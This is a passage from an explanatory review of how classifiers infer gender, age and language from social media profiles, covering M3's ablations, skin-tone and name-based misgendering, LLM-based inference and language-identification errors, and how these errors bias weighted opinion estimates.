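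The remaining technique was to hide inputs at random. Most of the final training hid each of M3's four inputs with a probability of 25%. A random pattern replaced a hidden picture, and an empty embedding replaced hidden text. This stops M3 from depending too heavily on one input and prepares it for incomplete profiles, which are common. Lupo and colleagues cite a Pew finding that almost 27% of US adults on Twitter have no text in their profile and 14% have no photo.

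### What happened when the developers removed parts of M3

Developers often test a design by removing parts of it and measuring what happens to accuracy, which is called an ablation study. Wang and colleagues tested each version of M3 on mostly English profiles, labelled from users' self-descriptions, and on profiles in all 32 languages, labelled by crowd workers. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Version of M3 | Gender, mostly English | Gender, 32 languages | Age, mostly English | Age, 32 languages |
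|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.918 | 0.915 | 0.522 | 0.425 |
| Without co-training and translation | 0.918 | 0.875 | 0.449 | 0.325 |
| Without pictures | 0.905 | 0.862 | 0.493 | 0.372 |
| Without text | 0.743 | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.359 |

Co-training and translation together raised M3's multilingual score from 0.875 to 0.915 for gender and from 0.325 to 0.425 for age. The largest gain was in recognising organisations, from 0.660 to 0.898. In these tests, extra training data made M3 more accurate in languages for which it had few labels, without any statistical correction afterwards. Age predictions were still far from reliable, scoring only about twice the 0.211 that random guessing achieves on the multilingual profiles.

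Wang and colleagues write that co-training and translation hurt performance on the mostly English profiles. In their results, only the organisation status score fell, from 0.917 to 0.898. The gender score did not change and the age score rose. They removed co-training and translation together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. They also did not report a version trained without hidden inputs.

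Removing pictures lowered the gender score by 0.013 on the mostly English profiles but by 0.053 on the multilingual ones. This fits the argument that visual cues carry over between languages better than text. Some of the difference may come from the labels, though, because the crowd workers looked at the pictures when they labeled the multilingual profiles.

### What labels by onlookers can show

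For the multilingual test, Wang and colleagues randomly sampled up to 200 Twitter users in each language. Three crowd workers judged each profile from the same four inputs that M3 uses. Where they could, the researchers recruited workers who spoke the language, and otherwise workers from a country where it is a main language. They screened the workers with 30 test questions, at least 10 of which required knowledge of the language. They kept a label only if at least two workers agreed on it, which left 4,732 profiles.

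This procedure let the developers test M3 in languages for which they had no self-descriptions, but it measures agreement with the workers' guesses, which can be wrong. If a 45-year-old uses a photograph from ten years ago, the workers and M3 may both choose "30 to 39". Their agreement would count as a success, even though the person ends up in the wrong stratum.

The test is also easier than real use because it leaves out profiles on which the workers disagreed. A researcher who applies M3 to a whole sample has to label such users or drop them. The workers agreed less on age than on gender, so the age test probably lost more difficult cases.

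M3's score for age ranged from 0.28 in Bosnian to 0.73 in Slovenian and Welsh. Wang and colleagues call these figures F1 scores in the text and accuracy in the chart's caption. If they are accuracies, then with at most 200 profiles per language, each has a margin of error of at least 6 percentage points, which is far too small to explain the whole range. The score also does not simply follow the number of speakers, since Slovenian and Welsh both have few speakers.

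The developers don't explain the differences. The mix of ages may vary between languages, and a sample in which most users clearly belong to one age band is easier to label. Or crowd workers in some languages may have judged age differently. Either way, the average for 32 languages is a poor guide to how well M3 will do in one of them. A study that compares Bosnian and Slovenian users by age would rely on labels of very different quality for the two groups.

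### Skin tone and the choice of metric

Accuracy can also vary with a user's appearance. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that infer gender from faces, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Two earlier collections of test images consisted of about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned people, so the researchers assembled a more balanced one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist definitively classified skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the upper three types "darker". All three programs made most of their errors on darker-skinned women. They mislabelled these women 21% to 35% of the time, and lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time.

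Wang and colleagues ran M3 on these images and compared the results with the published ones for Microsoft and Face++. They concluded that M3 was much better on darker-skinned women and that it was least accurate on darker-skinned men. In their table, however, M3 correctly labelled 86.0% of darker-skinned women, the lowest share of any group, and 99.7% of darker-skinned men.

Both statements rest on the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues give the number of images as 3,964, which is the total of the three collections that Buolamwini and Gebru compared, but M3's percentages fit the 1,270 parliamentarians. For the darker-skinned ones they imply this confusion matrix:

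| | Labelled woman | Labelled man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 233 | 38 | 271 |
| Darker-skinned men | 1 | 317 | 318 |
| Total | 234 | 355 | 589 |

M3 labelled 38 women as men and one man as a woman. The 38 errors reduce recall for women to 86.0% (233 of 271) and precision for men to 89.3% (317 of 355), because the 355 people labelled as men include those women. That precision is the lowest in M3's results, and it appears to be why Wang and colleagues called darker-skinned men the least accurate group, even though M3 labelled all but one of these men correctly.

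The comparison with the commercial programs has another problem, because *Gender Shades* appears to swap the names of precision and recall. Buolamwini and Gebru write that Microsoft's program made no errors on South African men, so its recall for them must be 100%. But their table gives 100% as the "positive predictive value" (precision) and 84.2% as the "true positive rate" (recall). The group sizes also fit the figures better if the names are switched back. Wang and colleagues used the standard definitions for M3 but copied the commercial results as published, so rows with the same name contain different measures.

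Read as printed, the table credits M3 with 99.6% on darker-skinned women against Microsoft's 79.2% in one row, and 86.0% against 92.1% in another. M3 looks far better or clearly worse, depending on the row. With recall compared to recall, the results are:

| Share labelled correctly | M3 | Microsoft | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 86.0% | 79.2% | 65.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 99.7% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
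| Lighter-skinned women | 99.0% | 98.3% | 94.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 99.5% | 100% | 99.2% |

For darker-skinned women, M3 was 7 percentage points more accurate than Microsoft and 20 points more accurate than Face++. The gap between its best and worst groups was also smaller, at 14 points compared with 21 for Microsoft and 34 for Face++. But M3 still did worst on darker-skinned women, who accounted for 38 of its 44 errors on all 1,270 faces.

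All three systems have their lowest precision for darker-skinned men, so which group appears disadvantaged depends on the metric. Recall better shows how a system treats people, because it measures how often members of a group get the right label. Precision also depends on the mix of people tested. If these parliaments had twice as many darker-skinned women, M3's precision for darker-skinned men would fall from 89% to 81%. Both metrics matter for weighting. In the actual sample, M3 would count 14% too few darker-skinned women, and 11% of the darker-skinned people it labeled male would be women.

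Wang and colleagues suggest that co-training may reduce this kind of bias because the unlabelled profiles add a wider range of people to the training data. They did not report results on these images for a version without co-training, so the improvement could have other causes. The commercial results, from tests in April and May 2017, were also out of date. In a repeat of the audit in August 2018, the gap between the best and worst groups had shrunk to 1.5 points for Microsoft and 3.6 for Face++.

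The images come without biographies or handles, so the test covers only what M3 infers from pictures. On a real profile, a clearly female name could prevent some of these errors, but most profile pictures are harder to classify than official portraits.

### How researchers have used M3, and what is replacing it

Wang and colleagues used M3's labels to estimate how likely people in each stratum were to be on Twitter, and released the software. Public health researchers used it during the COVID-19 pandemic. *The Evolution and Disparities of Online Attitudes Toward COVID-19 Vaccines* compared attitudes between groups that M3 had labelled. The researchers checked M3 on a subset of the tweets they studied and found a macro-F1 of 0.96 for gender and 0.73 for age, well above the scores that Wang and colleagues reported. Since M3's accuracy varies this much between datasets, a published score is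 a poor substitute for checking M3 on the data being studied.

Published scores are also easy to misread. *Exploring public sentiment and vaccination uptake of COVID-19 vaccines in England* gives M3's "overall" macro-F1 as 0.915, which is the score for gender alone, though it also mentions a precision of about 40% for age.

Others have used M3 for weighting, as its developers intended. *Comparing methods for creating a national random sample of twitter users* used M3's gender and age labels to make samples of 10,000 users more representative. In *Fake News Detection via Wisdom of Synthetic & Representative Crowds*, t'Serstevens, Cerina and Piccillo (2024) used the labels in MRP to estimate how many people in each US state share fake news. M3 labelled 57% of their X users as 40 or over, and the researchers were surprised by how closely the inferred ages and genders matched the census. X's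 users are younger than the population, so the match may reflect who posts about COVID-19 and politics, or it may come from labelling errors, and the labels alone are not enough to tell which.

M3 was built for Twitter. Lupo and colleagues report that in early 2023, after Elon Musk's takeover, the company shut down the interfaces they had used to collect data. Researchers who still had data from the renamed platform kept using M3, for instance in *Birds of a feather*, a study of false claims about avian influenza on X.

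General-purpose AI models are now replacing M3. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, compared M3 with OpenAI's GPT-5 on US profiles, using names, biographies and pictures. GPT-5 chose the correct age band out of three for 66% of users, and M3 did so for 51%. GPT-5 was right about gender for 98% of users and M3 for 94%. The researchers excluded users whose gender or age was unclear, so both systems would probably do worse on a random sample.

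Some newer methods also use posts. *Polarization by Default* (2026) gave two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, each user's biography and up to 20 recent posts, and accepted a label only when both models chose it. The models agreed 79% of the time on average, compared with 70% without biographies. The same post may mislead both models, so a label they agree on can still be wrong.

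## Which people do gender and age classifiers get wrong?

Researchers need self-reported attributes to find out which people a classifier puts in the wrong stratum, and they need them from enough people to compare small groups. The best evidence of this kind is about names.

### Names

For *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) emailed 139,882 addresses of people who had published in sociology, economics or communication journals. About 14% replied, giving a sample of 19,924 scholars who reported their gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. The researchers ran each scholar's published name through four programs that infer gender, including M3 without pictures or biographies, and compared the results with the gender the scholar had reported.

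The most popular of the programs, Genderize.io, uses first-name records from many countries. It misgendered 4.6% of the scholars. It mislabelled women 3.5 times as often as men, or about 6.5% of women and 2% of men. It was wrong about all 139 non-binary scholars, because it can only label people as men or women. The other three programs produced the same general pattern.

Ethnicity made a larger difference. Genderize.io rarely mislabelled white or Hispanic scholars. It made somewhat more errors on Korean scholars than on Indian or Japanese ones, and far more on Chinese and Vietnamese ones. It labelled 43% of Chinese women as men and 13% of Chinese men as women. At these rates, if it labelled everyone in a sample of 100 Chinese women and 100 Chinese men, it would count 70 women and 130 men, and a third of the people labelled as men would be women. A researcher who weighted this balanced sample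 by inferred gender would count each person labelled as a woman nearly twice as much as each person labelled as a man.

Much of the error in inferring gender from Chinese names comes from databases writing them in Latin letters. 张伟 is a man's name and 张薇 a woman's, but both become "Zhang Wei". A classifier that sees only the Latin spelling can't tell them apart, even with more training data. Spanish names keep most of their gender information in English-language databases.

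In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) estimate this limit. They took 10,000 given names in Latin letters from a register of about 30 million shareholders of Chinese companies, deliberately including many ambiguous ones. A program that knew exactly how many women and men had each name, and always chose the more common gender, would classify 79.7% of people correctly on average.

Lockhart and colleagues also found more errors among sexual minorities and people with disabilities. Part of the reason is that these groups overlap with non-binary people, who made up 60% of the scholars with disabilities whom Genderize.io mislabelled. Among cisgender scholars, those with disabilities were still 60% more likely to be mislabelled. Among scholars who had changed their first name, Genderize.io mislabelled 9% of the women and 1% of the men.

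Wherever opinion varies with ethnicity, sexuality or disability, these patterns make a name classifier's errors depend on opinion.

Accepting only confident labels does not solve the problem. Lockhart and colleagues excluded names that a program left unlabelled, and large differences between groups remained when they repeated the analysis with a threshold of 99%. Stricter thresholds also leave more people out. Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, found that three services could get more than 98% of their labels right if they left up to a quarter of names unlabelled.

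Scholars sign articles with something close to their legal name, but many social media users don't use theirs, so the overall error rate of 4.6% is a poor guide to the error rate on Twitter. Lockhart and colleagues expect the rates for particular groups, such as Chinese women, to carry over better.

### What X infers about its own users

Platforms can infer gender from far more than a name. When users have not given their gender, X assigns one from their "profile and activity" and shows it in their account settings. Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025), in *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms*, surveyed 1,523 X users in November 2023. They asked the about 720 users who had not told X their gender to look up the label and report whether it was right. Of these, 72 (10%) said it was wrong.

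| Group | Wrong label | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 47 of 367 | 13% |
| Men | 25 of 355 | 7% |
| Straight | 24 of 457 | 5% |
| Not straight | 48 of 265 | 18% |
| Cisgender | 38 of 637 | 6% |
| Not cisgender | 34 of 86 | 40% |

(The paper gives 52 errors for cisgender users, but it also states that 599 of the 637 had the right label, which leaves 38.)

The gap between women and men is the least certain of the three. Leaving out people who identified as neither lowered the error rates to 8% and 4%, and the difference was only just statistically significant. The gap by sexual orientation is clearer, but orientation may not be its cause. In a regression that included sex, orientation and gender expression, only gender expression still clearly predicted a wrong label. For users whose expression did not fit the norms for their sex, the odds of a correct label were about a seventh of those for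 other users. Straight and non-straight users who presented their gender in similar ways may therefore have had similar error rates.

X does not publish how its classifier works. One respondent whom X had labelled male suspected it did so because they often posted about research and politics. If that is right, X's classifier makes the same kind of error GPT-4o made with speeches in the European Parliament, when it mistook women for men because they spoke about topics associated with men.

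The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Their average age was 31; 61% lived in Europe and 28% in Africa. People who decline to state their gender may also be harder to label than others, so the 10% is not an error rate for X as a whole. Still, both X and Genderize.io make more errors on women and sexual minorities, even though they use very different information.

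### Nicknames, missing photographs and sparse profiles

A classifier can treat every profile the same way and still make more errors on some groups, because groups differ in what they put in their profiles. Wood-Doughty, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *How Does Twitter User Behavior Vary Across Demographic Groups?*, give two examples. If one group uses nicknames more often, a name classifier will make more errors on it. If a group seldom posts pictures of themselves, a study that relies on pictures will include too few of its members.

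Suppose a name classifier labels 95% of real names correctly but only 50% of nicknames, which is no better than chance. If 20% of older users and 50% of younger users go by nicknames, recall will be 86% for older users and 72.5% for younger users. If people with unpopular opinions prefer to hide their names, recall will also vary with opinion within each age group.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues had no self-reported attributes, so they could not measure such error rates and studied agreement between classifiers instead. They sampled a million users from tweets posted in 2016, all with fewer than 500 followers, and ran four gender classifiers on them. Two classifiers used names, one used the accounts a user followed, and one used the words in the user's tweets. At least two classifiers agreed on a gender for 59% of users, at least three for 15%, and all four for only 2%. Missing predictions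 as well as disagreement lowered these figures. The classifier based on followed accounts assigned no gender to users who followed none of the 1,066 accounts on its list, and the one based on tweets assigned none to users whose tweets contained no words in its vocabulary.

The classifiers agreed more often about users with older accounts. Half of all the users had joined before October 2014, compared with 72% of those with three or more matching labels and 86% of those with four. Among users labelled as women by at least two classifiers, 55% gave a location in their profile, and this rose to 63% when at least three agreed. Agreement was less related to how often people tweeted. The median was about 200 tweets a month whether two classifiers agreed or three.

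A researcher who keeps only the users on whom several classifiers agree will therefore keep people who joined early and reveal a lot about themselves. Weighting by gender and age doesn't correct for this, because users who reveal little are missing from every gender and age group. Biographies seem to be especially important for classification. *Polarization by Default*, the study that accepted a label only when two language models agreed, did not try to label Bluesky and Reddit users because it had no biographies for them. Without biographies, the models could determine whether a user belonged to a minority in only about 30% of cases.

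### Why age is harder than gender

Age is much harder to infer than gender from every part of a profile. Yang and colleagues, who compared M3 with GPT-5, measured this by giving the model more and more information about 263 American X users. They found these users by searching for birthday posts such as "turning 25", so most of the ages rest on the users' own statements. For gender, annotators relied on pronouns, first names and selfies. (The paper refers at one point to a hand-labelled subset of 120 profiles, but elsewhere it describes labels and results for all 263.)

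| Information given to the model | Gender correct | Age band correct, out of six | Correct or adjacent age band | Average age error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 94% | 35% | 77% | 10.0 years |
| Names and biography | 94% | 44% | 80% | 8.6 years |
| The same and one post | 95% | 51% | 86% | 7.1 years |
| The same and three posts | 97% | 52% | 86% | 6.9 years |
| The same and a picture | 98% | 58% | 90% | 5.5 years |

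The researchers used GPT-4o for the last row because, they write, they could not send images to GPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface.

The gender figures probably make the model look more accurate than it is, because the annotators used some of the same cues as the model and the researchers replaced users whose gender or age was unclear. Even with all its inputs, the model got age wrong in about 42% of these relatively clear cases.

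One reason is that the visible cues to age are weak. A first name usually indicates gender, because parents give most names mainly to girls or mainly to boys, but it is a weaker clue to age because a name can stay in fashion for twenty years. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 inferred that a user was between 18 and 34 because the user's name had become popular between the late 1990s and the 2010s. Those ages cover two of the six age bands, and the model had to choose one.

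What people post about can also indicate their age, but this cue may fail in the samples that opinion researchers use. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 posts by 1,000 X users who had reported their age in a survey. News and social issues accounted for 15% of the posts by users aged 18 to 24 and 49% of those by users aged 65 and over. A classifier that has learned this pattern will tend to classify people who post about politics as older. A researcher who selects users because they post about politics will then undercount the young ones.

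Age bands also divide a continuous scale at arbitrary points, so a man of 34 and a man of 35 belong to different strata even if their profiles are identical. About two thirds of the model's errors put a user in an adjacent band when it had only names, and about three quarters did when it had all the information. Such errors do little harm where opinion changes slowly with age, unless most of them are in the same direction.

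An age classifier can only mistake members of the youngest band for older people and members of the oldest band for younger ones. In a hypothetical sample of 100 young, 100 middle-aged and 100 old users, support for a policy is 70%, 55% and 40% respectively. A classifier labels 60% of each group correctly, puts the remaining young and old users in the middle band, and splits the remaining middle-aged users evenly between the other two. The middle band then contains 140 people instead of 100. Measured support is about 66% among those labelled young and 44% among those labelled old, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 22.5.

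Classifiers can assign the most common ages in their training data too often. Suppose the data contain nine users in their twenties for every user over 60, and a phrase is four times as common in the biographies of the older users. The odds that someone who uses the phrase is over 60 are then 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. A classifier trained to maximise accuracy will therefore label that person as in their twenties, even though the phrase is evidence of old age. If the training data had equal numbers of both groups, the probability would be 80%. Similarly, programs trained to predict age in years by minimising squared error will predict something close to the average age in the training data when cues are weak.

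A classifier trained on users of X is therefore likely to miss older people, the ones whose weights are largest.

### Do large language models do better?

On average they do, as the comparison between GPT-5 and M3 showed. But given names, biography, posts and a picture, the model got age, gender and race all correct for only 49% of users. A researcher who defined strata by all three attributes would have put about half of the sample in the wrong stratum.

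It is less clear whether language models treat groups more equally. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues examined this in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* by giving models with web access only an X username and asking for the user's age, gender, socioeconomic status and political orientation.

One study used 48 X accounts created for the purpose, with posts written by GPT-4o to match an assigned age, gender, class and political orientation. X suspended 21 of them. On the remaining 27, GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3, were less accurate about the age and class of female accounts than of male ones. A small open model based on Llama 3 labelled no accounts female. GPT-4o was worse at recognising conservatives than liberals, and o3 was worse at recognising liberals.

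With 27 accounts, any of these differences could be due to chance. The test also partly measures how well the models recognise the stereotypes GPT-4o produces, because GPT-4o wrote the posts to fit a demographic description.

The researchers then tested GPT-4o and o3 on 1,384 real accounts, whose owners had reported their attributes in a 2018 survey. Most of the differences disappeared, and neither model was significantly less accurate about women's age or status than about men's. However, o3 still identified men's gender more reliably than women's, and GPT-4o was still significantly worse at inferring the political orientation of conservatives. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the gaps on the invented accounts reflected a bias against accounts with little activity, though the small number of those accounts could explain the gaps equally well.

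The age results are hard to interpret because everyone from 25 to 64 counted as one category. The median participant was 33 in 2018, so always answering "25 to 64" would probably have scored well. A model can be accurate on this test even if it cannot tell people in their thirties from people in their fifties.

Neither model's accuracy on gender or age differed significantly between liberals, moderates and conservatives. This is the most useful finding for opinion research, and one of the few direct checks, on real accounts with self-reported attributes, of whether labelling errors vary with people's politics. It is somewhat reassuring, but errors could still depend on people's opinions even if accuracy is equal across these groups.

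Suppose a model correctly labels the gender of 95% of liberal women and conservative men, but only 85% of liberal men and conservative women. If all four groups are the same size, accuracy is 90% for both liberals and conservatives. But the people labelled as women will be 55% liberal and those labelled as men 45% liberal, a gap of 10 points where none exists. GPT-4o's confident mistakes about members of the European Parliament ran in this direction. To detect the problem, a researcher needs to know the recall for each combination of gender and politics.

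Newer models differ widely in how easily writing style misleads them about age. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness, by a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The youngest had written the most formal answer. When the models had to match the answers to the writers, DeepSeek V4 attributed his to one of the adults in 90% of trials, GPT-4o in 81% and Claude Fable 5 in 8%. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-4o usually chose the woman, which would put him in the wrong stratum for both gender and age.

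The task became much harder when Lee did not tell the models which ages to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, coming within three years of the 17-year-old's age in 33% of trials. Claude Fable 5 did so in 26%, and three models never did. For five of the six models, a researcher could not have filtered out the mistakes by asking how sure the model was, because its stated confidence in the matching task was either unrelated to being right or higher when it was wrong. These results show that some current models take formal writing as a sign of age, but they can't provide an error rate for social media because they come from three short texts, selected because they defied expectations.

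None of these studies compares self-reported attributes across languages. The people in Alizadeh and colleagues' survey lived mostly in Britain, the United States, Canada, Spain, Italy and Portugal, but the main results combine them all. The multilingual test of M3 relied on annotators' judgements. For names, though, Pipal and colleagues' Chinese data allow a comparison between language models and an older tool:

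| Program | Names it labelled | Agreement with the name's majority gender | Mostly female names labelled female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genderize.io | 79% | 70% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 88% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 85% | 10% |

The two language models look more accurate because they mostly returned "Unknown" when a name was difficult. Haiku and Genderize.io were equally accurate on the names that both labelled. Gemini was still more accurate than Genderize.io on the names that both labelled, at 88% to 81%. But a sample labelled by either model would omit most people with ambiguous names, and Haiku would identify very few women.

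Missing labels can distort a comparison even if the remaining labels are correct. Pipal and colleagues also used Haiku to infer the race of North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Haiku gave no usable label for 75% of Black voters and 68% of white voters. The Black voters it labeled "Unknown" were 55 years old on average, compared with 50 for all Black voters in the sample.

White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but the gap was 10.3 years according to Haiku's labels. Differences between the voters Haiku labelled and those it didn't account for 4.4 of the 6 extra years. Weighting the labelled voters by race would not reduce the estimated gap, because the labelled Black voters are younger than the Black voters they would represent.

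## How do errors in identifying language affect who is counted?

Language identification can exclude people from a study before anyone labels their gender or age. Researchers often begin by running posts through a language identifier, a classifier that assigns each post a language, and discard the posts their other software can't process. *Evolving linguistic divergence on polarizing social media* (2023), for example, excluded every tweet that Twitter's software had not tagged as English.

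Researchers also use language as an attribute, to compare language groups or to choose a sentiment classifier built for each post's language. *An Analysis of Twitter Discourse on the War Between Russia and Ukraine* (2023) broke down pro-Ukrainian and pro-Russian tweets by Twitter's language tags.

When a study uses language to group people, a wrong label puts a person in the wrong group, with the same consequences as a wrong age or gender. The error removes the person from the sample if the study uses language to decide whom to include. Weighting can make the remaining members of a stratum count for more, but it can't recover the missing members' views if they differed from those of the people who remain.

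### How identifiers work, and what defeats them

Most language identifiers rely on n-grams, short sequences of characters such as "ing" in English or "sch" in German. During training, the program estimates how strongly each n-gram indicates each language. It then combines the estimates for the n-grams in a new post to compute a probability for every language. The popular free program langid.py works roughly like this, as do the newer GlotLID and OpenLID, which also use whole words. A news article contains thousands of n-grams, but a four-word post has so few that one odd spelling can change the result.

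The text used to train language identifiers makes these errors worse. *A Dataset and Classifier for Recognizing Social Media English* (Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor, 2017) lists the usual sources as Wikipedia, news reports, and government and legal documents, which contain little slang or dialect. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett and O'Connor, 2017) quotes the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!", which the program langid.py labelled Danish with a probability above 99.9%. In African-American English, "den" means "then" and "finna" means "about to".

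Other posts are hard to classify because they mix languages (code-switching), while most identifiers choose only one. Transliteration makes identification harder too, because it removes the cue of script. Hindi and Urdu are easy to tell apart in their own scripts, but many people type both in Latin letters. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word meaning "complete", which speakers of either language may spell "sampoorn" or "sumpoorn". Even humans cannot always tell closely related languages apart. *Incorporating Dialectal Variability for Socially Equitable Language Identification* (Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2017) cites a Bosnian tweet about a chocolate biscuit recipe that would be identical in Croatian.

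### Dialects of English

Blodgett and O'Connor measured how often language identifiers fail to label African-American English as English. They matched 59.2 million tweets, sent in the United States in 2013 with a location attached, to census data on the racial make-up of each neighbourhood. They then used a statistical model to find which words were typical of tweets from Black and from white neighbourhoods. For each group, they sampled 2,500 tweets in each of four length ranges, using only tweets in which the model attributed more than 80% of the words to that group. Nearly all 20,000 tweets were in English, so almost any other label was an error.

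| Share labelled English | Up to 5 words, Black-aligned | Up to 5 words, white-aligned | Over 15 words, Black-aligned | Over 15 words, white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0% | 70.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| IBM Watson | 62.8% | 77.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6% | 94.2% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Twitter | 54.0% | 73.7% | 98.5% | 95.1% |

The gaps were largest for very short tweets, which made up 42% of Black-aligned tweets. Twitter tagged 54.0% of the very short Black-aligned tweets as English, compared with 73.7% of the white-aligned ones. A researcher who kept only the very short tweets tagged as English would therefore have undercounted opinions in Black-aligned tweets by 27% relative to those in white-aligned ones. For longer tweets the gaps were mostly a few percentage points, and among the longest, Twitter tagged a larger share of the Black-aligned tweets as English.

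These are not error rates for Black and white users, because no user had reported their race and the 80% rule selected for the most distinctive wording. Blodgett and O'Connor point out that not all African-Americans speak the dialect and not all its speakers are African-American.

The software they tested is old, but the problem persists. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters that developers use to select training text for language models. Thirteen, including language filters, gave lower scores to web pages in African-American English than to pages in the English associated with white Americans.

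Jurgens and colleagues found a similar pattern across countries and built an identifier, EquiLID, to reduce it. For training data, they looked for users with at least 20 tweets, at least 95% of which an existing identifier had labelled as the same language. They assumed that these users wrote only in that language and relabelled all their tweets to match. This changed the label of 9.4% of the tweets, and a check of 500 showed that the old label had nearly always been wrong. EquiLID was therefore trained on tweets that older identifiers had mislabelled. The researchers also added slang, African-American English and artificial posts in two languages to the training data.

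They then collected 984,000 tweets containing English health-related terms from cities in 25 countries. In a sample of 1,000, 99.4% were in English. The poorer and less developed the country, the more of its tweets langid.py and another standard identifier, CLD2, failed to recognise as English. EquiLID improved recall by 23.9% in Nigeria and 17.4% in India. But if the old identifiers misread most of a user's tweets, that user never passes the 95% rule, so people with the least recognised dialects are still missing from EquiLID's training data.

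### Recent tests on social media and smaller languages

Newer identifiers cover far more languages but are not always better on tweets. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) compared eight identifiers. When each was scored only on the languages it supports, GlotLID's macro-F1 fell from 0.96 on professionally translated sentences to 0.72 on tweets, while that of the much older langid.py fell from 0.91 to 0.77. For posts that mixed two languages, the test was whether an identifier's two most probable languages were both right. The best result was 16%, for Basque and Spanish, and most results were close to zero.

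*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on a different social media collection, where OpenLID scored 0.89 on the 62 languages it covers. On the paper's new collection of web text in 109 languages, which native speakers had labelled, most identifiers scored below 0.70 even on languages they support. Even these scores may be too high, because the researchers used existing identifiers to find the text, so writing that no identifier recognises could not enter the test.

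General-purpose language models have also been tested on a mixture of test sets. GPT-5 scored 0.92 to GlotLID's 0.94 on 76 widely supported languages, but 0.67 to GlotLID's 0.91 on African languages. Newer models may have narrowed this gap.

Averages over many languages hide the worst cases. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLID-v3*, tested a new version of OpenLID on 123 Twitter users who write in Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian. Some users count under more than one language because their text is valid in several. The published recall and precision imply these numbers:

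| Language | True cases | Cases given this label | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnian | 21 | 43 | 16 |
| Croatian | 22 | 15 | 12 |
| Serbian in Latin script | 94 | 29 | 29 |

The identifier labels twice as many texts Bosnian as there are, and finds fewer than a third of the Serbian ones. If a researcher used these labels to compare opinion between the groups, 63% of the "Bosnian" group would be mislabeled. The previous version of OpenLID had no category for Serbian in Latin script, and about half the web text collected with it as Bosnian was Serbian.

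Rare languages are also prone to false positives. Fedorova and colleagues cite an identifier with a median F1 of 98% on test data. When its developers used it to collect web text in individual languages, the median precision was only 5%, because even a low error rate on very common languages produced more false matches than correct ones.

### What a filter does to an estimate

Suppose 20% of a population belongs to group A, whose members often write in a dialect, and 80% to group B. Seventy percent of group A and 40% of group B support a policy, so overall support is 46%. A researcher collects one post from each of 1,000 users, 200 in group A and 800 in group B. The language filter wrongly drops 20% of group A's posts and 5% of group B's.

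| | Posts | Dropped | Kept | Support among kept, if opinion is unrelated to dropping | Support among kept, if dropped A users are 90% in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 40 | 160 | 70% | 65% |
| Group B | 800 | 40 | 760 | 40% | 40% |
| All, unweighted | 1,000 | 80 | 920 | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| All, weighted by group | | | | 46% | 45% |

If the dropped users hold the same opinions as the rest of their group, weighting A and B back to 20% and 80% gives the correct 46%. This works only if the researcher knows who belongs to each group. Weighting by age and gender alone would leave the estimate at about 45.2%, unless those traits happened to account for the difference between the groups.

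In the last column, 36 of the 40 dropped members of group A support the policy. Support among those who remain is 65%, and weighting the group as a whole cannot bring it back to 70%. As when a label loses some of its members, the error is the share lost times the difference in mean opinion between those kept and those lost: 0.2 × (65% − 90%) = −5 points. A researcher could easily miss the problem in the national estimate, which is off by only one point because the group is small, but a study of group A's views would be off by five points.

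Collecting more posts per user helps, since a user is excluded only if the language filter drops all of their posts. But the filter may drop nearly all posts by people who write mostly in dialect, and a study that counts posts instead of users still undercounts these people.

Opinion and language can be closely related. In *Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context*, Atienza-Barthelemy, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) analysed tweets from autumn 2017, when Catalonia held its disputed referendum. Opponents of independence wrote mainly in Spanish, while supporters used Catalan and Spanish about equally. A Spanish-only filter would therefore remove many more posts by supporters than by opponents, even if it identified every post's language correctly. The researchers inferred opinions from retweets and counted retweets when measuring language, so the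 method may account for some of this relationship. But Stewart, Pinter and Eisenstein (2018), in *Sí o no, ¿què penses?*, also found that pro-independence tweets were more likely to include Catalan.

### Language is not country, ethnicity or citizenship

Language tags are readily available and locations are scarce, so language can be used as a substitute for location. *Crisis-induced differences in attention towards Ukraine in Twitter 2008-2023* (2026) grouped tweets by language and related the pattern for some languages to changing attitudes towards Russia in Germany, Finland and Italy. Inferring country from language is plausible for Finnish, which has few speakers outside Finland, but German tweets also come from Austria and Switzerland, and English or Spanish ones could come from dozens of countries. The language of a post also does not show whether its author can vote.

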